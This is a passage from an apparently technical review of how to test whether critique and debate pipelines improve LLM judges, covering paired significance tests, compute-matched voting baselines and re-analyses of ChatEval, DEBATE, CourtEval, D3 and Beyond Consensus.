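If critique does nothing useful, good and bad flips are equally likely and z is usually between −2 and 2.

| Good flips | Bad flips | Gain (points) | z | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 31 | 3.1 | 2.11 | 0.035 |
| 80 | 61 | 3.1 | 1.60 | 0.11 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if critique has no effect on accuracy. Both pipelines have a net gain of 19 correct verdicts, but only the gain of the pipeline with fewer flips is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The other pipeline flips so many verdicts that a net gain of 19 could easily be luck. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the two accuracies.

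Ignoring the pairing also wastes information. If the judge starts at 70% and the developer treats the two accuracies as if they came from separate test sets, the p-value is about 0.23 in both cases.

McNemar's test works for right-or-wrong verdicts. For Spearman correlation or RMSE, researchers can use a paired bootstrap. They draw thousands of random samples from the test texts, allowing repeats, and calculate the measure for both methods on each sample to see how much the difference varies. *Beyond Consensus* used 10,000 samples and kept the same six judge models in each, so its p-values cover uncertainty about the texts but not about how other models would behave.

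### Repeated runs, many comparisons and tuning

A paired test on one run can still mislead, because language models may answer the same prompt differently, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) compared ways for customer-service agents to share information about failed attempts. On the first attempt at each task there was nothing to share, so the methods should have performed alike. But on 100 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, one method beat another by 18 points (p = 0.012 after correction for three comparisons). In a second run, the same method was 3 points behind.

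They had planned to report on the sharing methods but wrote about the noise instead. Of ten published gains from multi-agent designs that they looked up, seven were smaller than 12 points, the upper limit of their estimate of the difference between two set-ups that should have been equivalent. This shows why a single run isn't enough, though it doesn't show that those gains are false, since the models and tasks differ. Judging a pair of answers takes far fewer steps than a customer-service conversation, so the noise should be smaller, but developers still have to measure it.

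Detecting small gains also requires large test sets. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculate that when two systems disagree on 32% of tasks, a test needs about 1,003 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain. By the same formula, detecting a 3-point gain when verdicts flip on 13% of pairs, as in the 50-and-31 example, requires about 1,140 pairs, nearly twice as many as JudgeBench has.

Making many comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. A developer who removes each of three agents on each of five test sets makes 15 comparisons. If no agent has any effect and the tests are independent, there is a 54% chance that at least one result will have a p-value below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so with 15 comparisons a result needs a p-value below 0.0033. Even with only two comparisons, the threshold would be 0.025, and the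 result of 0.035 would not be significant. Holm's correction is slightly less strict because it applies the full division only to the smallest p-value and relaxes the threshold for each one after it.

Tuning prompts on the test set is harder to detect because the failed attempts rarely appear in the paper. If a developer tries 20 wordings for the attack agent, none of which improves accuracy, and each flips 81 of 620 verdicts at random, the best of the 20 will appear to gain about 2.7 points on average. That is almost the whole gain in the flip example. Developers can avoid this problem by choosing prompts on one set of texts, fixing them, and running the final comparison on another.

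Searching for a good pipeline design carries the same risk. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a search over 20 designs, none of which had a real advantage. Reporting the winner without accounting for the search produced a false gain in 24.6% of cases, compared with 2.0% for a test that accounted for it.

The baseline should be tuned as carefully as the pipeline. If a developer spends weeks on an attack agent's prompt and five minutes on the single judge's, the comparison partly measures effort. Wording can also differ by accident. In *Beyond Consensus*, the single judge for English summaries was told to be "strict and consistent", but the single judge for Korean essays was not.

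### Matching the computation

Ablations within a pipeline cannot show whether a simpler method would have used the same computation better. To test that, a developer needs a baseline with matched compute, usually a vote over several verdicts sampled independently from one judge.

Many apparent gains disappear against this baseline. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine studies of multi-agent systems, mostly on answering questions and writing code. In 123 comparisons the multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model, but in 53 of those it failed to beat a vote over several answers. Against votes or baselines with matched resources, multi-agent systems were on average 4.2 points less accurate. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this average doesn't represent the whole field. Still, it is a good reason to distrust any result that is compared only with a single model call.

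In one of the audits, Jwalapuram and colleagues compared six systems that design their own teams of agents with a vote over five answers from one model. The vote usually matched or beat the teams, some of which cost about ten times as much. However, teams running on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained on very hard mathematics questions.

They also built a counterexample using a financial task that involved finding prices in long tables and calculating profits. A vote with GPT-5 scored 57.0%, while a team with roles designed by experts scored 96.5% at a similar cost. The team had a program that divided the work and made the final comparison, which the single model didn't have. The result shows the value of a well-designed workflow with code, but it doesn't separate the agents' contribution from the program's. A pipeline whose rule-checking agent runs code has the same problem, so the single judge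 it is compared with should have access to that code too.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave one agent and five multi-agent designs the same budget of thinking tokens, which a model spends on reasoning before it answers. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and debate 38.0% over four models and two sets of questions. With only 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, debate averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%. Equal budgets did not guarantee equal use. In a single call, Gemini 2.5's visible reasoning stopped well short of its limit, while several calls under the same total limit produced more. Researchers should therefore record the tokens each method actually uses.

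Their explanation is based on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that an agent's message can't contain more information about the right answer than the material the agent worked from. If the attack agent and the judge read the same article, an objection adds no new evidence about the fire. It can still help a judge that overlooked a sentence, since real models don't make full use of a long text. Tran and Kiela expect multi-agent systems to become competitive when models underuse their text this way. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists three other cases in which communication might help: the agents hold different evidence, an outside check filters their changes, or the agents run on models that make different errors.

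Matching the number of calls isn't the same as matching tokens, because agents in a debate also read one another's messages. If K agents debate for T rounds and read only their peers' latest messages, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that the debate costs as many tokens as

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers, where r is the reply's share of the tokens in a single call. Five agents debating for three rounds make 15 calls. If the reply is a fifth of each call, the debate costs as much as 15 + 2 × 5 × 4 × 0.2 = 23 independent answers, so a vote over 15 would be too weak a baseline.

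Matching computation exactly is often impossible, but it isn't always necessary. Showing that a pipeline is better requires a baseline that uses at least as much computation, while a baseline that uses the same amount or less is enough to show that it isn't. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own test with the small Llama model, a vote over 16 answers scored 58.1% with 13,982 tokens, and debate scored 56.7% with 19,571. The difference in accuracy is well within chance, but debate clearly wasn't worth the extra tokens.

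One such baseline needs no extra calls. If several judges score a text before debating it, the developer can combine those initial scores and compare the result with the scores after the debate.

### The minimum set of conditions

To learn whether one critic improves a judge, and why, a developer needs at least these conditions besides the full pipeline:

| Condition | What a comparison with the full pipeline tests |
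| --- | --- |
| The best single judge, tuned as carefully as the pipeline | Whether the pipeline improves accuracy at all |
| Independent verdicts from that judge, combined by a vote or an average, using at least as many tokens as the pipeline | Whether the gain is more than the effect of extra computation |
| The pipeline with the critic in a neutral role | Whether the critic's role matters |
| The same agents and roles, scoring independently with no exchange | Whether reading one another's arguments matters |
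| The pipeline without the critic | Whether the critic is worth keeping |

With two or three added agents, a developer can test every combination and see which agents depend on each other. Every condition should use the same model, texts, tools and evidence, with prompts fixed before the final test. The developer should run each condition several times and publish the accuracies along with the verdicts that changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

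## Developers' own tests against human ratings

Developers of critique pipelines usually compare them with a single judge on texts that people have rated. *ChatEval*, *DEBATE*, *CourtEval* and *D3*, which appeared between 2023 and 2026, all beat the single judge in these comparisons. Three of the four also tested whether the role prompts made a difference. None of the four reports how well a simple vote over single-judge verdicts would have done with the same amount of compute.

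### Different roles in one discussion

*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sets up a discussion among LLM judges with different role prompts: a member of the public, a critic, a news author, a psychologist and a scientist. The critic must question the others' judgments. Each agent sees the question, the two answers and the discussion so far. In the main set-up, two agents speak in turn, twice each, and the program combines their verdicts by a vote or an average.

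The first test used 80 open-ended questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Three people had compared each pair, and the majority view counted as correct. With ChatGPT as the judge, accuracy rose from 53.8% with one agent to 60.0% with two, or five more correct verdicts. With GPT-4 it rose from 61.3% to 63.8%, or two more. Even if the discussion corrected five of ChatGPT's verdicts and spoiled none, all five changes would go the same way by chance about 6% of the time.

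Chan and colleagues then gave both ChatGPT agents the same role prompt, which called each of them an annotator. Accuracy fell back to 53.8%, the same as the single agent's. The number of agents and turns had not changed, so it appears that the gain depended on the different roles and that conversation alone added nothing. The control is well designed, but it rests on the same five verdicts from one model, and later tests of ChatEval have been less favourable.

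The roles didn't suit the questions very well. The member of the public was supposed to be interested in "the story" and in updates on an investigation, and the news author had to check consistency with the original article. But the questions, such as how to deal with stress, came with no story or article. If the roles helped, it was probably by making the agents look for different things rather than by adding expertise.

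Adding agents helped ChatGPT reach 62.5% with three or four roles, but it did worse with five. Longer discussions brought no clear improvement. However, Chan and colleagues also report 60% for what appears to be the same three-agent set-up in another experiment. That two-question difference is as large as the whole gain with GPT-4.

On Topical-Chat, the set of rated dialogue responses, discussion raised GPT-4's average Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.658 to 0.684. The correlation rose for naturalness (0.532 to 0.630) but fell for groundedness, or how well a response uses a given fact (0.774 to 0.722). Chan and colleagues emphasise a lead of 0.096 over the published result of G-Eval, a single-judge method from 2023 in which the model reasons through evaluation steps and weights the possible scores by their probability. But their single agent already led G-Eval by 0.070, so discussion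 added only 0.026 to the lead.

### A critic that attacks the score

Kim and colleagues built *DEBATE* around the stance of one critic. It has three agents and works as follows:

1. The user supplies the text, the task and a criterion, such as the coherence of a summary.
2. The Commander sends these to the Scorer and asks for a score with reasons.
3. The Scorer replies with both.
4. The Commander passes the score and the reasons to the Critic.
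5. If the Critic objects, the Commander sends its objections to the Scorer, which scores the text again.
6. The Critic examines the new score. The process repeats until the Critic writes "NO ISSUE" or the debate reaches its limit on rounds.

The Scorer's latest score is final, so the Scorer is both the judge and the refinement agent. The Commander keeps the record, because an LLM call doesn't retain information from earlier calls, and makes no evaluation of its own.

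The Critic has to attack the score rather than the text, and in both of the full examples that Kim and colleagues print, it argues for a higher score. In one, the Scorer gave a summary 1 out of 5 for fluency because it had names in lower case and a stray space before an apostrophe. The Critic called these errors minor, and the Scorer raised the score to 5, which was also the human rating. With a neutral critic, the Scorer raised it only to 2. The pipeline therefore came to agree with people by overlooking real errors. In *Beyond Consensus*, by contrast, a judge with a strict role prompt pushed scores below the human ratings.

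The main ablation keeps all three agents and changes only the Critic's role prompt. These are the average Spearman correlations with human ratings:

| Test set and model | Single judge (G-Eval) | Neutral critic | Devil's advocate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SummEval, GPT-4 | 0.533 | 0.507 | 0.597 |
| SummEval, GPT-3.5 | 0.387 | 0.350 | 0.472 |
| Topical-Chat, GPT-4 | 0.623 | 0.649 | 0.729 |
| Topical-Chat, GPT-3.5 | 0.394 | 0.363 | 0.452 |

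The neutral critic did worse than the single judge in three of the four comparisons. The devil's advocate beat the neutral critic in all four, by 0.080 to 0.122, which is the best evidence in any of these studies that an attack agent's role matters. The G-Eval prompt asked for a score only, while *DEBATE*'s Scorer gives reasons, which might improve its scores without any critic. But the Scorer also gave reasons when the critic was neutral, and it usually did worse than G-Eval, so giving reasons is less likely to explain any advantage *DEBATE* has over G-Eval.

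The two critics differ in more than their stance, though. The devil's advocate is told to reason step by step, unlike the neutral critic. The neutral critic is also told to reply that there are no issues if it finds the score acceptable, an instruction missing from the devil's advocate's standard prompt. This instruction probably ends more debates early, so the devil's advocate may have had more rounds and more computation. Kim and colleagues don't report how many rounds each critic used.

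They also tried two intermediate stances for the critic and found that harsher critics did better. However, the prompts don't get steadily harsher, since the "moderately negative" critic is told to assess scores leniently and the "weakly negative" one is not. A more convincing result is that a longer, more elaborate devil's advocate prompt scored almost the same as the original (0.601 against 0.597), so the gain doesn't seem to depend on one particular wording.

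How much the devil's advocate improved on the neutral critic depended on the criterion. With GPT-4 on SummEval, the improvement was 0.132 for fluency but only 0.015 for factual consistency, where a critic could have checked the summary against the article. On Topical-Chat, by contrast, the devil's advocate did better by 0.170 for groundedness but slightly worse for engagingness, which is a matter of taste. Kim and colleagues don't explain the difference, and these results don't support the simple rule that critics help most with claims they can check.

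On average, results improved with more rounds up to the fourth, then got slightly worse with a fifth. Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found that further rounds added nothing measurable on code and logic puzzles. Kim and colleagues also tested a fourth agent, the Tie-Breaker, which reads the whole debate and decides the score if the Critic is still objecting at the round limit. The Tie-Breaker improved the neutral version, but not to the level of the devil's advocate. Using the Tie-Breaker and the devil's advocate together gave the best result.

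The Spearman figures also don't show that *DEBATE* was sometimes too harsh. It gave 7.7% of the summaries a 1 for fluency, while people gave that score to 0.6%. A developer who rejected every summary that *DEBATE* gave a 1 would throw out many that people thought were fine.

### Adding a defender

*CourtEval*, by Kumar and colleagues, adds a Defender to this design. A Grader scores the text, a Critic challenges the score, the Defender challenges the Critic, and the Grader scores again. A Controller passes messages between them. The Defender is meant to keep a harsh Critic from pushing the score too low.

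In one printed example, the Grader gave a summary 3 for coherence. The Critic argued for 1, and the Defender argued for 2 instead of defending the original score. The Grader settled on 2, which matched the human score.

Kumar and colleagues give two conflicting descriptions of the process. In the prose, the Defender reads the Critic's objections and answers them. In the algorithm, the Controller sends both agents only the task and the score, so the Defender has no objections to answer. The stopping rules also differ. Either agent can end the process in the prose, but both must find no issues in the algorithm. Anyone rebuilding the system would have to decide whether the Defender answers the Critic or both agents review the score separately.

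With GPT-4o on SummEval, *CourtEval* had an average Spearman correlation of 0.621 with human ratings. Kumar and colleagues report 0.592 for *DEBATE* and 0.517 for G-Eval on the same model. On Topical-Chat, the printed averages are 0.736 for *CourtEval*, 0.685 for *DEBATE* and 0.622 for G-Eval. The first two don't match the means of their four criteria, which are 0.748 and 0.671. *CourtEval* also beat *DEBATE* on both test sets with GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini Pro.

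The paper, including its appendices, reports no test that removes one of the roles. The only evidence that the Defender helps is therefore the comparison with *DEBATE*, which also differs in its prompts and stopping rule. A second critic, a neutral third agent or the additional model call alone might have produced the same improvement.

Some of the published figures are also unusually regular. In the Gemini results for Topical-Chat, all eight of *CourtEval*'s correlations for individual criteria exceed *DEBATE*'s by exactly 0.010. In the GPT-4o results for SummEval, all ten of *CourtEval*'s correlations equal, to three decimal places, 1.04 times those that Kim and colleagues had published for *DEBATE* with an earlier GPT-4. The baseline correlations in the same table are likewise all fixed multiples of Kim and colleagues' figures, 0.992 for *DEBATE* and ChatEval and 0.97 for G-Eval. Kumar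 and colleagues say they reproduced these baselines themselves, and they don't comment on the pattern. Until somebody repeats the experiment and publishes the score for each summary, the gain of 0.029 over *DEBATE* is weak evidence for adding a defender.

*CourtEval* is also slow. Kumar and colleagues estimate that each round takes three times as long as a single judge, so the four rounds they found useful take about 12 times as long. They estimate that scoring one summary on one criterion costs 3.8 cents, or about $240 for all four criteria on the 1,600 summaries. That estimate assumes token prices half those listed elsewhere in the paper.

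In the developers' error analysis, *CourtEval* was still too harsh about capital letters, informal phrases and abrupt transitions. It sometimes gave a fluency score of 2 or 3 for small slips where people gave 4 or 5. The Defender was supposed to prevent such penalties.

### Advocates and a jury

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2026) has agents argue about two answers instead of one score. Advocates argue for each answer as persuasively as they can, and a judge scores their arguments. Five jurors then read the transcript and vote. The jurors all run on the same model but have different personas, such as a retired ethics professor, a social worker and a technology entrepreneur.

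In the one-round version, three advocates per answer write arguments separately and another model call merges them. In the multi-round version, one advocate per answer responds to the other side and to the judge's comments for up to five rounds. The debate stops early if the scores settle or the token budget runs out.

Harrasse and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo for every agent and for the single judge:

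| Method | MT-Bench (%) | AlignBench (%) | AUTO-J (%) | Tokens per comparison on MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single judge | 72.5 | 68.0 | 70.3 | 850 |
| ChatEval | 78.2 | 75.1 | 76.5 | 2,800 |
| D3, one round | 85.1 | 82.3 | 83.9 | 3,050 |
| D3, several rounds | 86.3 | 83.5 | 85.2 | 4,650 |

These gains are much larger than ChatEval's original gains. Harrasse and colleagues present all three columns as agreement with people, but elsewhere they describe AUTO-J as based on GPT-4's judgments. If that description is correct, the third column measures how often one version of GPT-4 agrees with another.

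The ablation on MT-Bench varies the number of jurors and their personas:

| Jurors | Without personas (%) | With personas (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 72.5 | 74.8 |
| Five | 81.3 | 85.1 |

Going from one juror to five adds 8.8 points and the personas add another 3.8. Together these account for the whole 12.6-point gain over the single judge, leaving none to attribute to the advocates. A single juror without a persona scored 72.5%, the same as the single judge. Either the debate did not help that juror, or the juror did not read it and the table tests only voting and personas. The paper's abstract refers to ablations that isolate the contribution of debate, but none of them removes the advocates. To isolate that contribution, the paper would also need to test five jurors who read the two answers without any arguments and then vote.

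The table's voting gain of 10.3 points, from 74.8% to 85.1%, is also hard to reconcile with how often the jurors agreed. On average, two jurors with different personas agreed on 89.5% of verdicts. A majority vote beats the average juror by the most when three jurors are right and two are wrong, and in that case six of the ten pairs of jurors disagree. The vote therefore can't beat the average juror by more than two-thirds of the disagreement rate, or 7 points here. Perhaps the single juror was worse than the average of the five, or the two figures come from different sets of questions.

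The choice of jurors' personas made little difference. Harrasse and colleagues drew ten random sets of five from a pool of 50, and these averaged 85.9%, compared with 86.1% for the hand-picked set and 82.7% for jurors without personas. This fits the ChatEval result, where even unsuitable roles seemed to help. Personas raised accuracy from 75.2% to 80.9% on subjective questions, such as writing and ethics, but only from 80.1% to 80.6% on coding, mathematics and factual questions.

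D3's lead over ChatEval shrank from 6.9 points to 0.8 with a weaker model, Llama-3-70B. On 100 questions, the single judge scored 68.3%, ChatEval 73.1% and the one-round version of D3 73.9%, so D3 led ChatEval by less than one question. Harrasse and colleagues take the results as a sign that the gains come from the design and not from a proprietary model. D3 did still beat the single judge by 5.6 points.

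D3's token counts look low. Its one-round version needs about 14 calls: six for the advocates, two to merge their arguments, one for the judge and five for the jurors. Most of these calls include both answers, yet the reported total is only 3.6 times that of a single judge. The count may leave out some of the text that is reread across calls. If the reported counts are right, five independent single judges would use 4,250 tokens, fewer than the multi-round version, so a vote among them would have been a practical baseline.

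The rule for stopping debates early seems useful. Of 1,200 multi-round debates, 58% ended by the second round, and forcing debates to continue after the scores had settled changed only 6% of verdicts.

### Agents that refine the prompt

*Multi-Agent LLM Judge* (Cao, Driouich and colleagues, 2025) uses three agents to improve a single judge's prompt before judging starts. The first picks a few varied examples, the second tries the current prompt on them and explains the mistakes, and the third rewrites the prompt. They repeat this until the prompt does well enough or has gone through ten rounds. The judge then works alone, using one call per verdict. Because no agent examines its individual verdicts on new texts, the finished judge does not meet the definition of a critique pipeline.

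In the first test, the judge had to recognise correct answers to questions, given a reference answer. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. AUC was 0.78 with the initial prompt, 0.83 with the chosen examples added, and 0.91 after the agents rewrote the prompt.

Cao and colleagues then used the same prompts to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. The correlation with human ratings rose from 0.67 with the initial prompt to 0.77 with the examples and 0.81 with the rewritten prompt. The agents had refined the prompt on question answering, so this is a fairly good sign that the improvement wasn't specific to the first test.

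It isn't clear that the work needed several agents. The judge was GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the stronger GPT-4 rewrote its prompt, and Cao and colleagues didn't test a prompt that GPT-4 had written in one attempt. Still, the experiment shows how much a better prompt can do for a single judge. The other developers compared their pipelines with single judges whose prompts hadn't been through such a process.

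### Baselines, test sets and models

The developers ran nearly all the competing methods themselves, and results for the same kind of baseline vary widely between papers. For a single GPT-4 judge on Topical-Chat, the average Spearman correlation is 0.588 in G-Eval's published results, 0.623 in the re-run by Kim and colleagues, and 0.658 for the single agent of Chan and colleagues. The prompts differed, and probably the versions of GPT-4 too. This spread of 0.070 is nearly as large as the 0.080 difference between Kim and colleagues' neutral critic and their devil's advocate on the same test set. Comparisons between papers are therefore nearly useless, and a comparison is trustworthy only when the same people ran both versions with the same model.

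Kim and colleagues report that they could not reproduce G-Eval's published performance, which they attribute to missing details, undisclosed prompts and changes OpenAI had made to its models. On Topical-Chat, their re-run scored higher than the published figure, so they don't appear to have weakened the baseline there.

The test sets are smaller than they appear. According to *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), SummEval's 1,600 summaries come from 100 news articles, each summarised by 16 systems, with ratings from three experts and five crowd workers. *DEBATE* and *CourtEval* calculate a separate correlation for each article and average them, so the sample is closer to 100 than to 1,600. Topical-Chat has 60 conversations with six responses each. With six responses and no ties, swapping two neighbouring ranks in an otherwise perfect order lowers the correlation by 0.057.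 Neither *DEBATE* nor *CourtEval* gives confidence intervals for its averages.

Kim and colleagues also compared stances, round limits and the Tie-Breaker on SummEval, one of the two test sets used for their main results, so some of the chosen version's advantage may come from tuning on that set. The Topical-Chat results are more reassuring, because the neutral critic and devil's advocate ranked in the same order there.

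The pipelines also used far more computation than the single judges. ChatEval's two agents make four calls, compared with one for a single agent. DEBATE can make nine calls in four rounds, not counting the Commander's, and CourtEval takes about 12 times as long as a single judge. Chan and colleagues' test with identical roles and Kim and colleagues' test with a neutral critic are good evidence that roles can matter within a discussion, but not that the discussion justifies the extra calls.

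The newest models in these studies are GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both from 2024, and none of the studies used a model that reasons at length before it answers. The gain from critique also did not change consistently with the strength of the judge. In ChatEval it fell from 6.2 points with ChatGPT to 2.5 with GPT-4, while in D3 it rose from 5.6 points with Llama-3-70B to 12.6 with GPT-4 Turbo. The size of these gains is therefore a poor guide to what a critic would add to a judge from 2026.

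## Re-tests that keep the model and change only the pipeline

Several studies from 2024 to 2026 compared critique pipelines with a single judge on the same model, and most found no gain from debate between judges. The most detailed, *Beyond Consensus* by Song, Kim and colleagues, examined whether debate brings judges closer to human scores and, if it doesn't, whether the roles or the exchange of arguments is the cause.

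### One judge against two debating judges

Song and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, three Gemma 3 models (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and two Qwen3.5 models (9 and 27 billion). Each model scored 600 Korean essays for content, organisation and expression, and 700 English summaries from SummEval for its four criteria, always from 1 to 5. They compared these conditions:

- **Single judge:** one model scores the text in one call.
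- **Strict judge alone:** the same, but the prompt says to assume that the text has flaws. An essay can get more than 3 on a criterion only if the judge finds specific evidence of quality.
- **Neutral debate:** two judges with the same balanced prompt score the text separately, then read each other's scores and reasons and revise their own, four times. The result is the average of their last scores.
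- **Strict-lenient debate:** the same, but one judge has the strict prompt and the other a lenient one, which sets a minimum of 3 unless the text has obvious flaws.
- **Strict-lenient debate with hidden scores:** the judges see each other's reasons without any numbers.

In an appendix they added a lenient judge working alone. These are averages over the six models:

| Condition | Essays: RMSE | Essays: Spearman | Essays: mean score | Summaries: RMSE | Summaries: Spearman | Summaries: mean score |
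| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 3.35 | 0.682 | 0.458 | 3.94 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 0.499 | 2.73 | 0.884 | 0.447 | 3.67 |
| Lenient judge alone | 0.582 | 0.478 | 3.57 | 0.498 | 0.417 | 4.23 |
| Neutral debate | 0.733 | 0.451 | 3.25 | 0.687 | 0.447 | 3.96 |
| Strict-lenient debate | 0.935 | 0.424 | 2.90 | 0.813 | 0.409 | 3.83 |
| Strict-lenient, scores hidden | 1.040 | 0.399 | 2.77 | 0.994 | 0.368 | 3.67 |

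The human raters' mean score was 3.49 for the essays and 4.29 for the summaries. The single judge did better than all three debates on both measures and both sets of texts, using one call compared with ten for each debate. Its lead over the strict-lenient debate was statistically significant on both sets (p < 0.0001), but its RMSE lead over the neutral debate on summaries was not (p = 0.32).

Hiding the scores made the results worse, and the two judges ended the debate further apart (0.39 points instead of 0.18 on essays). Seeing each other's scores seems to have helped the judges coordinate, so anchoring on them probably doesn't explain the loss.

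The averages combine models that responded very differently to debate. Gemma3-4B had about the same RMSE judging alone as in the strict-lenient debate, on both essays (p = 0.69) and summaries (p = 0.46). So did Gemma3-27B on essays (p = 0.85). Qwen3.5-27B did better in the neutral debate than alone on every measure. On essays, for example, its RMSE fell from 0.938 to 0.864 and its Spearman correlation rose from 0.534 to 0.558. It also had the highest average Spearman correlation of the models judging alone, so debate may work better for stronger judges, but this is a guess from one model.

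Song and colleagues also tried debates between two different models, one strict and one lenient, and then swapped the roles:

| Judges | Essays: RMSE | Summaries: RMSE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma3-27B alone | 0.528 | 0.414 |
| Gemma3-12B alone | 0.643 | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-9B alone | 0.640 | 0.750 |
| Gemma3-27B strict, Gemma3-12B lenient | 0.690 | 0.528 |
| Gemma3-12B strict, Gemma3-27B lenient | 0.639 | 0.505 |
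| Gemma3-27B strict, Qwen3.5-9B lenient | 0.746 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3.5-9B strict, Gemma3-27B lenient | 1.143 | 0.877 |

No pair did as well as Gemma3-27B alone. With the same two models, swapping which one was strict changed the essay RMSE from 0.746 to 1.143. These trials don't rule out a benefit from mixing models, because none of the mixed pairs had neutral roles and the results don't include Spearman correlations.

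### Whether the roles or the exchange cause the loss

Song and colleagues conclude that the loss comes mainly from the opposed roles, not the interaction. The RMSE results seem to support this at first. On essays, two neutral judges who debated had an RMSE only 0.089 higher than the single judge's, while the strict judge working alone had one 0.329 higher.

But they didn't test the strict and lenient judges scoring independently, with their scores averaged. Their published figures put a limit on how badly that would have gone, because the RMSE of an average of two sets of scores can't be higher than the average of the two RMSEs. For essays the limit is

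(0.973 + 0.582) / 2 = 0.778

The debate's RMSE was 0.935, so reading each other's arguments raised the judges' error by at least 0.157. That is more than half of the 0.291 gap between the debate and the single judge. For summaries, the limit is 0.691, almost the same as the single judge's 0.682, and the debate scored 0.813. Nearly all of the loss on summaries therefore appeared only when judges with opposed roles talked to each other.

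Without any exchange, the strict and lenient judges would have averaged 3.15 on essays. After the debate they averaged 2.90, so the lenient judge gave way more than the strict one. For GPT-4o-mini, the average fell from 3.08 before the first exchange to 2.45 after the last. One possible reason is that a lenient judge can't point to an absence of flaws in the way a strict judge can point to a particular flaw. The revision prompts told both judges to accept only what they could verify in the text, which would favour the strict judge.

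Song and colleagues call this strict dominance their central finding. They also say that the lenient prompt shifts scores only about a tenth as much as the strict one, but that ratio depends on their choice to measure shifts from the human mean. Measured from the single judge's scores, the lenient prompt raised essay scores by 0.23 and the strict prompt lowered them by 0.61. On summaries, the lenient prompt moved scores slightly more than the strict one (0.29 against 0.26), perhaps because the single judge's prompt for summaries already included an instruction to be strict.

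Measured by Spearman correlation, however, the exchange itself seems to harm the ranking. The strict judge alone ranked the essays almost as well as the single judge (0.499 against 0.504, p = 0.54), while the neutral debate fell to 0.451. If only the roles did damage, the strict judge should have ranked the essays worse than the neutral debate did.

However, that harm comes almost entirely from two models. In the neutral debate on essays, Spearman correlation fell by 0.157 for Gemma3-12B and 0.135 for Gemma3-4B, but by less than 0.01 on average for the other four models. Song and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison. In the strict-lenient debate, GPT-4o-mini's correlation fell the most, from 0.516 to 0.315, while the two Qwen models lost less than 0.01 on essays and gained slightly on summaries. Debate evidently makes only some models worse at ranking texts by quality.

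The distinction matters because a developer can correct a uniform shift in scores but not a scrambled ranking. After the strict-lenient debate, Qwen3.5-27B's essay scores had a mean of 2.32 and an RMSE of 1.281. Adding the missing 1.17 points to every score would cut the RMSE to about 0.5 without changing the ranking. GPT-4o-mini would still rank essays much worse after a similar correction than it did alone.

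### Why a strict critic helped in one study and a strict judge hurt in another

*DEBATE* found that a devil's advocate improved the ranking of summaries, whereas the strict judge in *Beyond Consensus* moved the result away from human scores. The results probably differ because the two agents had different jobs. The devil's advocate challenges the score, and in both examples printed in the paper it argued for a higher one. The strict judge looks for faults in the text, so it mostly pushes scores down.

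The critics also differ in how much influence they have over the final score. In *DEBATE* a single scorer decides, and it can ignore a bad objection. In the strict-lenient debate the strict judge supplies half of the final score, whether or not it persuades anyone.

The choice of measure also explains part of the conflict. If Song and colleagues had reported only Spearman, as Kim and colleagues did for their main comparison, the strict judge alone would have looked harmless, even though it marked essays 0.75 points below people on average. But the measure can't explain all of the conflict, because the strict-lenient debate also ranked the summaries worse than the single judge did, by 0.049.

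The baselines and models differed too. The G-Eval judge in *DEBATE* gave only a score, while Song and colleagues' single judge explained each score, which may have made it harder to beat. Models also respond very differently to role prompts. In *SLMJury*, a strict persona lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by about 12% when the model could reason for up to 8,192 tokens, apparently because it reversed correct verdicts as it reasoned. With only ten tokens, the strict persona had almost no effect. A lenient persona lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by about 10%, while the accuracy of the two best judges varied by less than 1% across six personas. In those tests, the judges were checking answers that were either right or wrong. On the essays, which have no objectively correct score, the strict prompt raised even Qwen3.5-27B's RMSE from 0.938 to 1.472.

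A prompt can make a judge stricter without giving it a strict role. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) covers 60 designs for a single judge. Longer, more detailed prompts lowered the rate of lenient verdicts from 81.3% to 52.4%, with little change in accuracy. Critique pipelines tend to have long prompts, so some of their strictness may come from prompt length.

One experiment could settle most of this. It would use the same model, summaries and number of calls, and vary whether the second agent only advises the scorer or contributes half of the score, and whether that agent is neutral, attacks the score in either direction, or always argues for a lower one. It would report both Spearman and RMSE, and include a version in which the agents score independently. If harsh agents improve the ranking when they advise but worsen it when they contribute half of the score,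 the pipeline's structure explains the conflict. If, in both structures, attacking the score helps and always arguing for a lower one hurts, the agent's role explains it. If neither pattern appears, the remaining possible explanations are the models and the baseline prompts, and the experimenter would have to repeat the test with GPT-4 and G-Eval's prompt.

### How far gains depend on the model and the test set

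In *ReIFE*, the largest test of judging methods across models, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2024) ran 15 methods on 25 open models. They used four sets of answer pairs in which people had marked which answer better followed the instruction. Two of the methods were debates in which one model played several roles, over one round or two. Liu and colleagues wrote their own prompts, so these debates are in the style of ChatEval but don't replicate it.

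| Method | LLMBar-Natural (%) | LLMBar-Adversarial (%) | MT-Bench (%) | InstruSum (%) | Average (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
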